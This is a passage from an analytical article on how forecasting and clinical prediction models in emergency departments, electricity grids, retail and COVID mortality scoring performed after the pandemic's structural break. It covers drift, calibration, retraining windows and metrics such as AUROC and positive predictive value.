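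A traditional seasonal model missed by an average of 9.60 patients a day. Two machine learning methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, missed by 9.61 and 9.64, and a neural network missed by 12.01. The best methods were off by about 14%, several times the error in Napoli and colleagues' adult departments, but those errors were monthly and are not comparable with daily ones. This department has about 85 visits a day, so if arrivals varied purely by chance, even a forecaster who knew the mean exactly would miss by about 7 on average. Much of that random variation averages out over a month.

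Huang and colleagues treat the fact that their data include the pandemic as evidence that the models withstand shocks. However, they report errors only for the whole period, nearly three years of which came before the pandemic. Their residuals centre on zero overall, but over-prediction in early 2020 could have offset under-prediction during the recovery. The study gives good grounds for choosing a simple seasonal model over a neural network, but it does not show how much worse any of the models became while the 365-day window still held crisis data.

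### Overfitting or regime change in Taiwan

Forecasts made after the pandemic can be poor for reasons other than the pandemic. In *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*, Kuan (2026) forecast weekly hospital admissions in Taiwan for enterovirus, a group of infections that mainly affects young children. Admissions averaged 165 a week before the pandemic and fell to 28 in 2020–2022. To avoid mixing data from before, during and after the pandemic, Kuan trained a random forest only on data from January 2023 to early October 2024 and tested it on the rest of 2024. The average error was 6.08% on the training weeks and 17.27% on the test weeks.

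Kuan suggests that the gap reflects a continuing epidemiological transition. Admissions averaged 127 a week in the test period, compared with 92 in the training period, which is consistent with another change of regime.

Overfitting is a simpler explanation, and the evidence favours it. The model had 60 inputs and only 91 training weeks. A random forest also tends to fit its training data very closely, because each week in that data was used to train most of the trees. The 6.08% therefore does not estimate forecasting accuracy, even in a stable regime.

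Kuan's own comparison supports the same conclusion. A similar model trained on 2008–2018 and tested on 2019, before the pandemic, had an error of 18.11%, so this method seems to produce an error of roughly 17 or 18% on new data even without a break. The later error also fits badly with a shift to higher admissions. A model trained on lower admissions should have predicted too few, but the later model predicted 8% too many.

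The other accuracy measure, R², seems to tell a different story. It is the share of the variation in admissions that the model explains, and it was 0.84 for the pre-pandemic test but only 0.22 for the later one. But R² depends on how much there is to explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the outcome)

Kuan's figures imply that weekly admissions had a standard deviation of about 87 in 2019 and about 27 in the later test, which covered autumn and early winter and missed the usual summer peak. The typical error, measured in admissions, was smaller in the later test. The results can be explained without a regime change, although 11 test weeks are too few to rule out a modest one.

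Kuan found the opposite problem when applying the 2008–2018 model to 2019–2022. The model tracked the collapse in admissions closely, with an R² of 0.92, but predicted an average of 84 a week when 64.5 occurred. Extending the test through 2024 raised the overestimate to 40%. None of these tests used a model trained on the years when admissions were low to forecast the recovery, although Kuan warns that such a model would risk forecasting too low.

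### Electricity: models that kept learning

Power companies receive new demand data every hour, so their models can adapt much faster than a monthly hospital forecast. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, tested how much frequent updating helps at 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne. They trained each model on three months of data, then either froze it or updated it after every new observation until the end of 2020. One of the updated models, FSNet, uses continual learning, which is designed to learn new patterns without losing old ones.

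They give full results for one group, whose average load was 160 kWh. The table shows the average errors, in kWh, of models that used only past load and the calendar.

| Method | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Between lockdowns | Second lockdown | After second lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS neural network, frozen | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| N-BEATS neural network, updated | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
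| FSNet, updated | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Copy of the same hour last week | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

From the first lockdown onwards, the frozen network was less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's figures. Updating the network recovered most of the lost accuracy. Easing restrictions did not restore the frozen network's accuracy, which was lowest during the reopening between the lockdowns.

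Prabowo and colleagues also found that lockdowns were easier to forecast than normal times, provided the model kept learning. Even with the best method for each group, errors were highest before the first lockdown in nine of the 13 groups and between the lockdowns in the other four. They suggest this is because demand varied less when the buildings were quieter.

There are two further reasons for caution. The errors are in kilowatt-hours, so a building that used half as much electricity would have half the error at the same percentage accuracy. The updated models had also been trained on much more data by the second lockdown than at the start of the test. The finding is still a useful warning that a model can look accurate during a crisis partly because the crisis has made forecasting easier. In eight of the 13 groups, the errors rose again after the second lockdown.

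A forecasting competition in early 2021 gives more detail on how fast a model should adapt. Entrants predicted the next day's hourly electricity demand in an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. The organisers called the setting "post-COVID", but the test ran from 18 January to 16 February, well before the pandemic ended. Florian Ziel, who placed third, observed in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) that forecasting was still complicated months after lockdowns.

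The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, started from models trained on data up to 1 January 2020 and let their coefficients change:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + random step with variance Q

y_t = θ_t′x_t + noise

Here y_t is the load, x_t contains inputs such as temperature, day of the week and recent load, and θ_t contains their coefficients. A Kalman filter revises θ_t after each new observation. If Q is zero, the coefficients are constant and old data never lose their weight. A larger Q makes old data lose weight faster, much as a larger α does in exponential smoothing. The table gives average errors in megawatts for two of the models. All versions, including the frozen ones, also had a correction based on the latest day's errors.

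| Treatment of the coefficients | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen on 1 January 2020 | 22.8 | 16.7 |
| Constant, re-estimated as data arrived | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Constant, but reset on 1 March 2020 | 14.4 | 35.4 |
| Drifting, with Q set on data before 2020 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Drifting, with Q set on 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 |

The approach in the third row is close to training a model on crisis data. The reset discarded most of what the filter had learned before March 2020, and afterwards the filter gave data from the spring lockdown as much weight as data from the latest week. This slightly improved the linear model but more than doubled the neural network's error compared with leaving it frozen. One reset followed by constant coefficients was a poor description of the series of changes the pandemic had brought, and letting the coefficients drift worked better for both models.

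As in Melbourne, the test period was probably easier to forecast than normal. The error of an unchanged model that used only past load fell from 27.0 MW in January and February 2020 to 14.6 MW in the competition. The frozen linear model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.8 MW between the same periods, and this small rise understates how badly outdated the model had become.

The winning team combined many such models, weighting each by its recent accuracy, and had an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of the load. The next two entries had errors of 11.85 and 11.89 MW, according to Farrokhabadi's leaderboard in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. Although their models were already adapting, the winners also adjusted their method by hand during the month in response to a few days of results. On 8 February, for instance, they relied on a single model because it had been the best over the previous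 week. De Vilmarest and Goude later calculated that the error would have been slightly lower, at 10.51 MW, without these changes.

### Retail: forecasts and the decisions based on them

In 2022 several large companies said they had planned for more demand than they got. Their statements, often cited as examples of failed forecasting, also describe business decisions, and none includes the forecasts behind those decisions.

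The distinction matters because a company can rationally plan for more than it expects to sell. Suppose each unit of missing capacity costs c_s in lost business and each unit of spare capacity costs c_e. The standard rule in inventory theory is to build until

P(demand ≤ capacity) = c_s / (c_s + c_e)

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the company should build enough capacity to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. It will then usually have a surplus, even if its forecast is perfectly calibrated. A surplus is evidence of a bad forecast only if it is larger or more frequent than the forecast implied.

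Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said on the company's earnings call of 28 April 2022 that it had decided in 2020 and early 2021 not to let warehouse space limit its growth. New buildings took a long time to arrive and the demand outlook was very volatile, so Amazon chose to build towards the high end of its forecast range. Olsavsky put the resulting extra cost at about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2022 compared with a year earlier, when Amazon's network had been unusually full. It is unclear from his statement whether the range itself was too high.

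Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, whose software runs online shops, told staff on 26 July 2022 that the company was cutting about 10% of its workforce. He wrote that Shopify had bet on the pandemic permanently moving online shopping's share of retail forward by five or even ten years and had hired accordingly, but that the share had since returned to roughly where pre-pandemic data would have placed it. An extrapolation that ignored the crisis data would have done better than one that treated the jump as permanent. Lütke also wrote that the company could not have been sure at the time and had expanded in case the change was real, and he took responsibility for that choice.

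When Target, the American department store chain, reported its results on 18 May 2022, it said that it had expected customers to shift their spending from goods to services but had underestimated the size of the shift. Comparable sales were still 3.3% higher than a year before, while inventory was 43% higher and included too many bulky items such as furniture and televisions. As with Airbnb's bookings, the total held up while its composition changed. On 7 June Target announced price cuts and cancelled orders, and lowered its expected operating margin for the quarter from about 5.3% to about 2%. Target had expected the pandemic pattern to end, but its buyers also needed an estimate of how far each category would fall, early enough to change orders that they had placed months in advance.

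## Predicting which emergency patients will be admitted, and how many beds they need

A volume forecast uses past totals and doesn't use information about the patients already in the building. By mid-afternoon, many of the patients who will need a bed that evening are in the emergency department, and staff have recorded their age, symptoms and test results. An admission model uses those records, so its forecast can rise as soon as a sicker group of patients comes in. But it also has more parts that a structural break can damage, and one can fail while the others still work.

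### From live records to probabilities

The pipeline that King and colleagues built at University College London Hospitals reads a copy of the hospital's electronic records that is less than five minutes out of date. It has seven steps:

1. Retrieve the records of everyone now in the department.
2. Estimate each patient's probability of admission.
3. Combine these into a distribution over the number of beds the patients will eventually need.
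4. Reduce each probability to allow for patients who will get a bed only after the next four or eight hours.
5. Combine the reduced probabilities into a distribution for that window.
6. Estimate how many people who have not yet arrived will need a bed within the window.
7. Add the results of steps 5 and 6.

Step 2 uses twelve models because staff learn more about a patient as the visit goes on. Each is an XGBoost classifier, a sequence of decision trees in which every new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The 30-minute model, for example, was trained on past visits that lasted longer than half an hour, using only what staff had recorded by that point. It makes predictions for patients who arrived between 30 and 60 minutes ago. Age and means of arrival matter most at the start of a visit, and laboratory results begin to matter after about an hour. Requests for a specialist's opinion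 are informative throughout.

King and colleagues judged these models mainly by log loss. If p is the predicted probability of admission, the loss is −ln(p) for a patient who is admitted and −ln(1 − p) for one who goes home. For a patient who goes home, a prediction of 90% gives a loss of 2.30, and a prediction of 50% gives 0.69. The later steps add up the probabilities, so their values matter as well as their order.

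### Three patients and a distribution over beds

If every patient had the same probability, the total would follow a binomial distribution, the case with which UCL CORU's *3a. Prepare group snapshots from patient snapshots* begins. (CORU is the university's Clinical Operational Research Unit, where much of the team works.) Real patients differ, so the calculation adds them one at a time. If a new patient has probability p,

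new chance of k beds = (old chance of k beds) × (1 − p) + (old chance of k − 1 beds) × p

The table applies this to the earlier example of three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Patients included | 0 beds | 1 bed | 2 beds | 3 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | – | – |
| First and second | 5% | 50% | 45% | – |
| All three | 4.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Three patients who each had a 0.5 probability of admission would have the same expected total, 1.5 beds, but the chance of needing all three would be 12.5%, nearly three times as high. Bed managers care about that difference. The hospital's first version gave them the number of beds they would need with at least 90% probability and with at least 70% probability, according to UCL CORU's *4. Specify requirements for demand prediction*. For the three patients in the table, both figures would be one bed.

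The calculation treats the patients' outcomes as independent, which is risky after a structural break because the errors in their predicted probabilities are then likely to have a common cause. King and colleagues use the example of 16:00 on 11 May 2021, when the department had 76 patients. If each had a true admission probability of 0.2, the number admitted would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A model that put every probability five percentage points too high would overestimate the expected number by 3.8, and the predicted distribution would not account for this error.

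### How long admission takes

Planners want to know how many beds they will need within a fixed window, so step 4 uses a time-to-admission curve. The curve gives the share of eventually admitted patients who have left for a ward within a given time of arriving. If P_A is that share at the patient's current waiting time and P_B is the share at the end of the window,

probability of admission within the window = P(admission) × (P_B − P_A) / (1 − P_A)

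Dividing by 1 − P_A excludes patients who left earlier, since this patient is still in the department. A regression adjusts the curve for the time of arrival and how full the department was.

Suppose the three patients have each waited two hours and the window is the next four. In a fast month, 20% of admitted patients reach a ward within two hours and 90% within six, so the fraction in the formula is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 87.5%. In a slow month, the figures are 10% and 55%, so the fraction is 50%.

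| Beds needed | Eventually | Next four hours, fast month | Next four hours, slow month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 10.9% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 45.5% | 36.1% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| **Expected number** | **1.50** | **1.31** | **0.75** |

A hospital that used the fast month's curve in the slow month would overestimate admissions in the window by 75%, even though it had each patient's chance of admission exactly right.

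University College London Hospitals faced this problem in 2020 and 2021. Staff dealt with patients quickly when attendances collapsed in late March 2020, but admission slowed as attendances recovered. A curve fitted to the whole period would have averaged the two conditions and matched neither. King and colleagues therefore fitted the curve to only the latest six weeks of data, and the live system recalculated it every night. The seven steps needed no other change for the pandemic data, although the team also fitted new admission models.

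Six weeks of data was enough because the curve is simple. The hospital admitted very roughly 2,000 emergency patients in that time, which is plenty for estimating how long admission takes but too few for fitting twelve models with many inputs each. Because the steps were separate, each could have its own training window, and the live system trained its admission models on data from November 2020 onwards, around the time Same Day Emergency Care changed how the department worked.

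The team later stopped learning the curve from data because English emergency departments have missed their waiting-time targets since the end of the pandemic, and a curve fitted to recent data would build that poor performance into the plan (UCL CORU, *3e. Predict demand from patients yet to arrive*). The bed managers asked for predictions that assume the department meets its target, for example that 80% of patients leave within four hours. King, Gillham and colleagues (2025) released *patientflow*, a package for this kind of prediction, and the hospital's pipeline now uses the target by default.

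With that choice, the output becomes an estimate of the beds needed if the department ran on time. When the department runs late, fewer patients than predicted will reach a ward within the window, so comparing the prediction with actual admissions would show an error even if every patient's probability of admission were right. In the table above, a department that set its target from the fast month but ran at the pace of the slow month would plan for 1.31 beds and fill 0.75.

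Step 6 forecasts how many patients who have not yet arrived will need a bed, so it has no patient records to use. King and colleagues counted past patients who had arrived after a prediction time and received a bed before the window closed. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, with terms for the time of day, the quarter of the year and whether it was a weekend. These later arrivals can make up a sizeable share of the total demand. In a worked example in UCL CORU's *4c. Predict emergency demand*, 79 patients are in the department at 22:00. The pipeline predicts that 8.0 of them will need a medical bed within eight hours if the department meets its target, and that another 2.1 patients will arrive and need one.

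### Results before and during the pandemic

King and colleagues trained and tested the pipeline separately on visits from before and during the pandemic. The errors below are average absolute errors for the eight hours after 16:00, with each error as a percentage of actual admissions in brackets.

| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 109,465 | 104,504 |
| Dates of all data | May 2019 – March 2020 | March 2020 – July 2021 |
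| AUROC of the twelve models | 0.82–0.90 | 0.68–0.90 |
| Pipeline's error | 4.0 admissions (17%) | 4.2 admissions (30%) |
| Benchmark's error | 6.5 admissions (32%) | 4.9 admissions (33%) |

The pipeline's error rose by only 0.2 admissions, but its forecasts became much less accurate relative to the number of patients. Judging by the percentages, the typical window had about 14 admissions in the later test, compared with about 24 before the pandemic. The pipeline's advantage over the benchmark also shrank, from 2.5 admissions to 0.7.

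The benchmark follows the hospital's own practice of taking average daily admissions over the past six weeks and subtracting the day's admissions up to 16:00. If the average is 50, it predicts 15 more admissions when 35 patients have already gone to wards, and 30 more when only 20 have. This is a fairly weak benchmark, because there is little reason to expect a busy day to bring a quiet evening. However, its short window lets it adapt to a new level of demand within six weeks, which may be why the pipeline outperformed it by less during the pandemic.

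The lowest AUROC, 0.68, shows that at least one of the twelve models had become much worse at ranking patients, possibly because the models depend on how long a patient has been in the department. Before the pandemic, the patients who stayed longest tended to be complicated cases. In a slower department, more of the patients still there after several hours may be ordinary cases waiting their turn, which would make a long stay a weaker sign of a complicated case.

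King and colleagues refitted the models to the pandemic data and found that performance was largely consistent and the same inputs remained important. They conclude from this that the models are relatively robust to the pandemic. Their results show that this design can work under new conditions after retraining, but not that the 2019 models would have kept working without it.

The pandemic test does include a small change in conditions. The team split its data by date, training the pandemic models on visits up to about February 2021 and testing them on the following spring and early summer, when attendances were climbing back to their old level. The term for the quarter of the year would have been a particular problem, because the only April to June in the training data was in 2020, the quietest stretch of the period. King and colleagues acknowledge that such models ideally need more than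 one full year of data and that their two years were very different.

### Six years in Perth

Williams and colleagues followed one model for much longer, at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. The model predicts admission from what a nurse records at triage, such as the patient's age, main complaint, urgency and previous visits. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on each quarter from 2018 to 2023, covering 455,496 visits. They started two other versions the same way but retrained one every quarter and the other every half-year on all the data so far.

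| | Original model, 2016–17 | Original model, 2018–23 | Retrained half-yearly, 2018–23 | Retrained quarterly, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The paper's abstract gives the bed error as 4.02 with quarterly retraining and 4.48 with half-yearly retraining. The results table and results text reverse the two, and the figures here are from the table.

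Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. For the original model, this gap was 4.7 percentage points. At about 208 visits a day, that would be an error of 9.8 beds if every group erred in the same direction. The actual error was 7.42 beds, so most of the miscalibration seems to have been in the same direction.

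The starting figure of 0.04 beds makes the deterioration look somewhat larger than it was. It probably comes from the tenth of 2016–17 visits that the researchers held back for testing, or about 18 patients a day, because the confidence interval around the AUROC for those years is about as wide as a sample of that size would produce. Scaled up to the whole hospital, the error would still be well under one bed.

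The original model ranked patients well by their chance of admission but predicted the total number of beds poorly. In 2016–17 the hospital admitted 30.7% of its emergency patients. Applying that percentage to each later year's visits, without using any patient details, would have given an average error of about 3.5 beds a day, less than half the model's. Yearly averages favour this simple rule because errors in different quarters can cancel, and quarterly averages don't measure the model's ability to follow changes from one day to the next.

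Performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022, and most sharply in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major COVID wave. The quarterly bed error ranged from 0.47 to 13.1, while AUROC stayed between 0.844 and 0.887.

Williams and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to covariate drift, which they measured with the population stability index. This index compares the distribution of an input in two periods. For patients' main complaints, it was above 0.25, the usual threshold for a large change, in all but one of the 24 quarters. It was therefore high for nearly all of 2018 and 2019, when the model was still performing well, and could not have been used to identify the quarters when the model's calibration was poor.

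Concept drift probably contributed too. The hospital admitted 28.1% of emergency patients in 2022 and 32.5% in 2023. Much of that increase more likely came from changes in who received a bed than from changes in the patients themselves, whose average age rose by only 1.7 years over the whole simulation.

The training method may also have contributed. The researchers used SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the less common outcome, in this case admission. A model trained on a sample with too many admissions tends to overestimate the probability of admission unless someone corrects it. UCL CORU's published code also balances its training data, but then recalibrates the probabilities. The low error in Perth in 2016–17 suggests that any such distortion was small at first.

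### Why ranking can survive when the total fails

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, it can stay the same after a break that ruins the total.

If a new service halved everyone's odds of admission, p / (1 − p), the three patients' true probabilities would fall from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.82, 0.33 and 0.05. Their order would not change, so the old model would rank them as well as before. But with twenty patients of each kind, it would predict 30 admissions when about 24 would occur.

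Discrimination can even improve while calibration deteriorates. AUROC tends to rise when patients become more varied, because a very sick patient is easier to tell apart from one with a sprained wrist than from a moderately sick one. This may explain why the original Perth model's AUROC was higher in the simulation than in 2016–17. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also improved, from 0.129 to 0.119. It depends on both ranking and calibration, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. A hospital that monitored only these two measures would have concluded that its model was improving.

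A model's ranking of patients by their chance of admission can become less accurate when conditions change. Duckworth and colleagues' model at Southampton, for instance, performed worse at the onset of the pandemic. A new service that took only patients with chest pain could also disrupt the ranking. Their chance of admission would fall while other patients' stayed the same, so a model built before the change would rank them too high.

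### Retraining on all past data

Retraining every six months cut the Perth bed error by 46% and retraining every quarter cut it by 40%, but the difference is probably noise. In the first and third quarters of each year, both versions had just retrained on the same data, so retraining more often could only help in the second and fourth. Williams and colleagues compared the two sets of quarters and found no clear benefit (estimated effect −0.12 beds, confidence interval −0.71 to 0.46). Their figures imply that the versions differed by about half a bed even when their training data were identical.

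Even in the two retrained versions, bed error rose over the six years, while AUROC gradually improved. Williams and colleagues say the likely reason is that each retraining used every visit since 2016, so a large recent change could still be a small part of the training data. The first quarter of 2018 made up 12% of the data when it entered the training set, but the first quarter of 2022 made up only 4%. The model's listed inputs did not include the date, so it had no direct way to distinguish the newer visits, which were a better guide, from the older ones.

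The effect resembles that of a moving average with crisis data in its window, except that the old data never leave. If n quarters of data precede a break and m quarters follow it, with similar numbers of visits in each, the share of the original bias that remains is roughly

n / (n + m)

For a break at the start of 2022, n is 24. After a year of retraining, 86% of the bias would remain, and the bias would not fall to half its original size until the end of 2027. This also helps explain why the retraining schedule made so little difference. Retraining twice as often adds the latest quarter sooner, but that quarter has very little weight.

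Keeping all the old data has an advantage when a crisis ends, because the years before it dilute the crisis data. By the end of 2022, visits since March 2020 made up only about 40% of the Perth training set, so the retrained models never depended on pandemic data alone. The London models did, but they were tested during the same pandemic. Neither study therefore reports what happens when a hospital trains a model on pandemic data and keeps using it, without retraining, after conditions change. The Perth records could be used to test this by training a model on 2020 and 2021 and running it unchanged through 2023, but the training data would contain few COVID patients because the state's first major wave came in 2022.

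## Tools built for COVID patients and kept in use

The hospitals in London and Perth would have wanted admission models even without a pandemic, and the Perth model was trained on data from two ordinary years. A score that estimates whether a COVID patient will die could be built only from records made during the crisis, often in its first few weeks. Its developers had no older data to offset those early records and no earlier version of the model to go back to.

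### Why scores from 2020 predict too many deaths

People in hospital with COVID became much less likely to die as the pandemic went on. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed 34,912 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group around New York City. Of those who arrived by 23 April 2020, 23% died within 28 days. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 12% for patients who arrived between then and the Delta period. The rate was 9.7% in the Delta period and 8.5% in the first months of Omicron.

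Better treatment is one likely reason a score comes to predict too many deaths. A score usually works from what staff know at admission, such as age and blood results. If an effective drug has become available since March 2020, a patient with the same results as someone admitted then gets the same predicted risk but is less likely to die. This change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome is called concept drift. A milder variant has the same effect, while a more dangerous one would make the score predict too few deaths.

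Vaccination keeps many people out of hospital, and those still admitted may be older or frailer than earlier patients. A score that includes age and other illnesses can partly adjust for that change. But vaccinated patients are also at lower risk than unvaccinated patients with the same characteristics, and a score from the spring of 2020 could not include vaccination status because there was no vaccine yet.

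Testing determines who counts as a COVID patient. If a hospital tests everyone it admits, its COVID patients will include people with a broken hip and a mild infection, few of whom will die of COVID. If it later tests only people with symptoms, those cases go unrecorded and the death rate among recorded COVID patients rises. The end of mass testing could therefore move a score's error in either direction.

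### Six hospitals after the first wave

Castro, McCoy and Perlis (2021), in *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, tested a risk score developed during the first wave, without recalibrating it, on 2,892 later patients at the same six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. The score used demographic details, other illnesses and laboratory results. They flagged anyone whose predicted risk would have been in the top fifth of the training data. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have the outcome.

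| | March – June 2020 | June 2020 – January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,877 | 2,892 |
| Average age | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| Needed mechanical ventilation | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Died in hospital | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| AUROC, death | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Positive predictive value, death | 46% | 22% |
| AUROC, any severe outcome | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Positive predictive value, any severe outcome | 55% | 25% |

The later patients were slightly older and had more long-term illnesses, yet their death rate was about half that of the earlier patients. This suggests concept drift, although the later patients may also have been less ill on arrival. Vaccination and Omicron can't explain the fall, because few people had been vaccinated by January 2021 and Omicron emerged months later.

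The positive predictive value can halve even if the tool separates patients as well as before. If p is the death rate, s the share of deaths that the tool flags and f the share of survivors that it flags,

positive predictive value = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

The paper's subgroup results imply that s stayed near 0.65 and f near 0.15. With those values, the 13.3% death rate among the 623 patients in the original test gives 40%, and the later rate of 5.8% gives 21%. The rarity of deaths therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop. (The subgroup results also imply an original figure of about 39%, lower than the 46% in the paper's text.)

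The tool still flagged about 18% of patients, compared with 21% in the original test, so its predicted risks had fallen far less than the death rate. About seven of every nine flagged patients survived. A hospital using the flag to reserve intensive care beds would have held many beds for patients who did not need them. Unflagged patients were as safe as before, with 98% surviving.

The stable overall AUROC also hid a problem with younger patients. Among those aged 50 to 69, the AUROC for death fell from 0.83 to 0.70. Of the 698 patients under 50, seven died, and the tool flagged none of those seven. A score can keep a good overall AUROC largely by ranking older patients above younger ones, even if it no longer distinguishes well between patients of similar age. However, these subgroup results are imprecise because only 34 patients under 70 died.

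### From Delta to Omicron in South Africa

A much larger test covers the arrival of Omicron. In *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* (2023), Fuller, Hasan and colleagues built a triage model that predicts whether emergency patients with suspected COVID in South Africa's Western Cape will die or need intensive care or breathing support within 30 days. They trained it on 282,051 patients seen between August 2020 and October 2021. The most informative inputs were the need for extra oxygen, blood oxygen level, consciousness and age.

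| Test group | Patients | Had the outcome | AUROC | Predicted ÷ observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape, same period as training | Random 20% | 4.0% | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Western Cape, November 2021 – March 2022 | 130,407 | 2.0% | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| UK, March – May 2020 | 18,960 | 22.1% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Sudan, January 2020 – December 2021 | 1,290 | 35.7% | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the Omicron period the model predicted an average risk of about 3.4%. Actual risk had fallen by two percentage points since the training period. The model's predictions fell by roughly a third of that amount because patients were arriving with less worrying measurements (covariate drift). The rest of the fall occurred because patients with the same measurements were now doing better (concept drift). The predictions did not reflect this second change, and it alone worsened the model's calibration.

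The patients were suspected cases, and only 24% of those in the original period had a positive PCR test. The seven hospitals recorded about 1,070 suspected cases a day in the Omicron period, up from about 710. More people were catching the virus, but doctors may also have begun to suspect it in patients with milder symptoms, which would lower the average risk even if the illness itself had not changed.

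A score built during a crisis can also underestimate risk. The new model did so in the UK because British patients in the first wave were far more likely to die or need organ support than the South Africans whose data was used to build it. An older regression model from the same research group had an AUROC of 0.79 on the British patients, compared with 0.72 for the new model, although the older model was less accurate in the Western Cape. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the newer, more flexible model may have learned patterns specific to local data.

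Another version was trained on patients from all the waves, to indicate how well the model might work in future ones. It had an AUROC of 0.91 and overestimated risk by only 7%. But its test patients came from a random sample of the same waves, so the training data already included Omicron and the result does not show how well the model would work after the next change.

### Survival models that check themselves

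Northwell's staff used a score called the NOCOS calculator to help decide on levels of care, discharge and staffing. It estimates the chance of surviving 28 days from six measurements at admission. Levy and colleagues designed a version that monitors its own calibration and updates when necessary:

1. Predict each patient's chance of survival at admission.
2. Wait 28 days for the outcome.
3. After every 500 new patients, measure the calibration error over the latest 2,000.
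4. If the error is above 0.03, update the model on those 2,000 patients. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

A calibration error of 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points between predicted and observed risk. The researchers fitted the original model to 7,346 patients from the first seven weeks of the pandemic. They then simulated the procedure, including the 28-day delay, on the records of 25,677 patients who arrived between April 2020 and April 2022, and compared several ways of updating the model.

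| What happens when the error is too large | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Shift all predictions up or down together | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Shift the predictions and change their spread | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 0.749 | 0.014 |
| Choose the inputs again and refit | 0.758 | 0.019 |

Without updates, the model's average error was larger than the patients' actual death rate of 10.9%. If nearly all of the errors were overestimates, the model kept predicting for two years that about 23% of patients would die, which was the death rate during the first wave in the spring of 2020.

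Applying a single shift to the predictions reduced error by about 95% as much as the chosen recalibration method did. The relationship between patients' measurements and their relative risk had therefore stayed fairly stable, but the overall level of risk had changed. Results were similar for ordinary logistic regression and XGBoost. Levy and colleagues preferred recalibration to refitting because it needs fewer patients and keeps the same inputs.

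They also calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly identifies as high-risk and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The unchanged model's net benefit was negative over a wide range of penalties, so doctors would have done better to ignore the model. The updated versions generally had a positive net benefit.

The speed of the procedure depends on the number of patients. Northwell admitted an average of 2,000 COVID patients every eight weeks, but they came in waves. The window moves quickly during a surge and slowly in a lull, so at the start of a new wave it may consist mostly of patients with the previous variant. The 28-day delay makes this worse. As COVID admissions become rarer, 2,000 patients will cover a longer period, and a hospital may have to choose between an outdated sample and a very small one.

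### A mortality model checked in 2023

Those three tests ended by April 2022, before the pandemic ended. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) followed a model into 2023. Intensive care doctors entered twelve measurements into a phone app, which used two neural networks to estimate the patient's risk of death. One network also estimated the uncertainty of its predictions. Deployment began in January 2021, and the researchers never retrained either network.

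The researchers collected data on 59 patients in 2021 and 25 in the first five months of 2023, but recorded outcomes for only 21 of the first group and 22 of the second. Between 2021 and 2023, the AUROC of the network with uncertainty estimates fell from 0.99 to 0.88, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. The doctors' predictions were equally accurate in both years. The researchers conclude that the model withstood a large shift in the data.

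With so few patients, each one changes the accuracy by nearly five percentage points. About 80% of the 2021 patients with known outcomes died, compared with 8% in the training data. Staff may have been more likely to record deaths than survivals, in which case these patients were not typical of the people the app assessed. The doctors' lower accuracy in 2023 suggests that the later cases were harder to predict, so the model's decline may not be due to its age.

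The model was trained on nearly 200,000 intensive care records from two databases that predate the pandemic, so none of them came from COVID patients. The study is therefore weak evidence that an older model kept working during and after the crisis, and it doesn't show how a score developed in 2020 would perform in 2023.

### CPAS: a national planning system in 2020

Hospitals also needed to know how many COVID patients to expect. In England, University of Cambridge researchers worked with NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, on the COVID-19 Capacity Planning and Analysis System (CPAS). NHS Digital's *Trials begin of machine learning system to help hospitals to plan* (2020) announced the first trials on 20 April 2020. The system went live in four hospitals that week, according to Computer Weekly's *Machine learning to help hospitals predict Covid-19 demand*.

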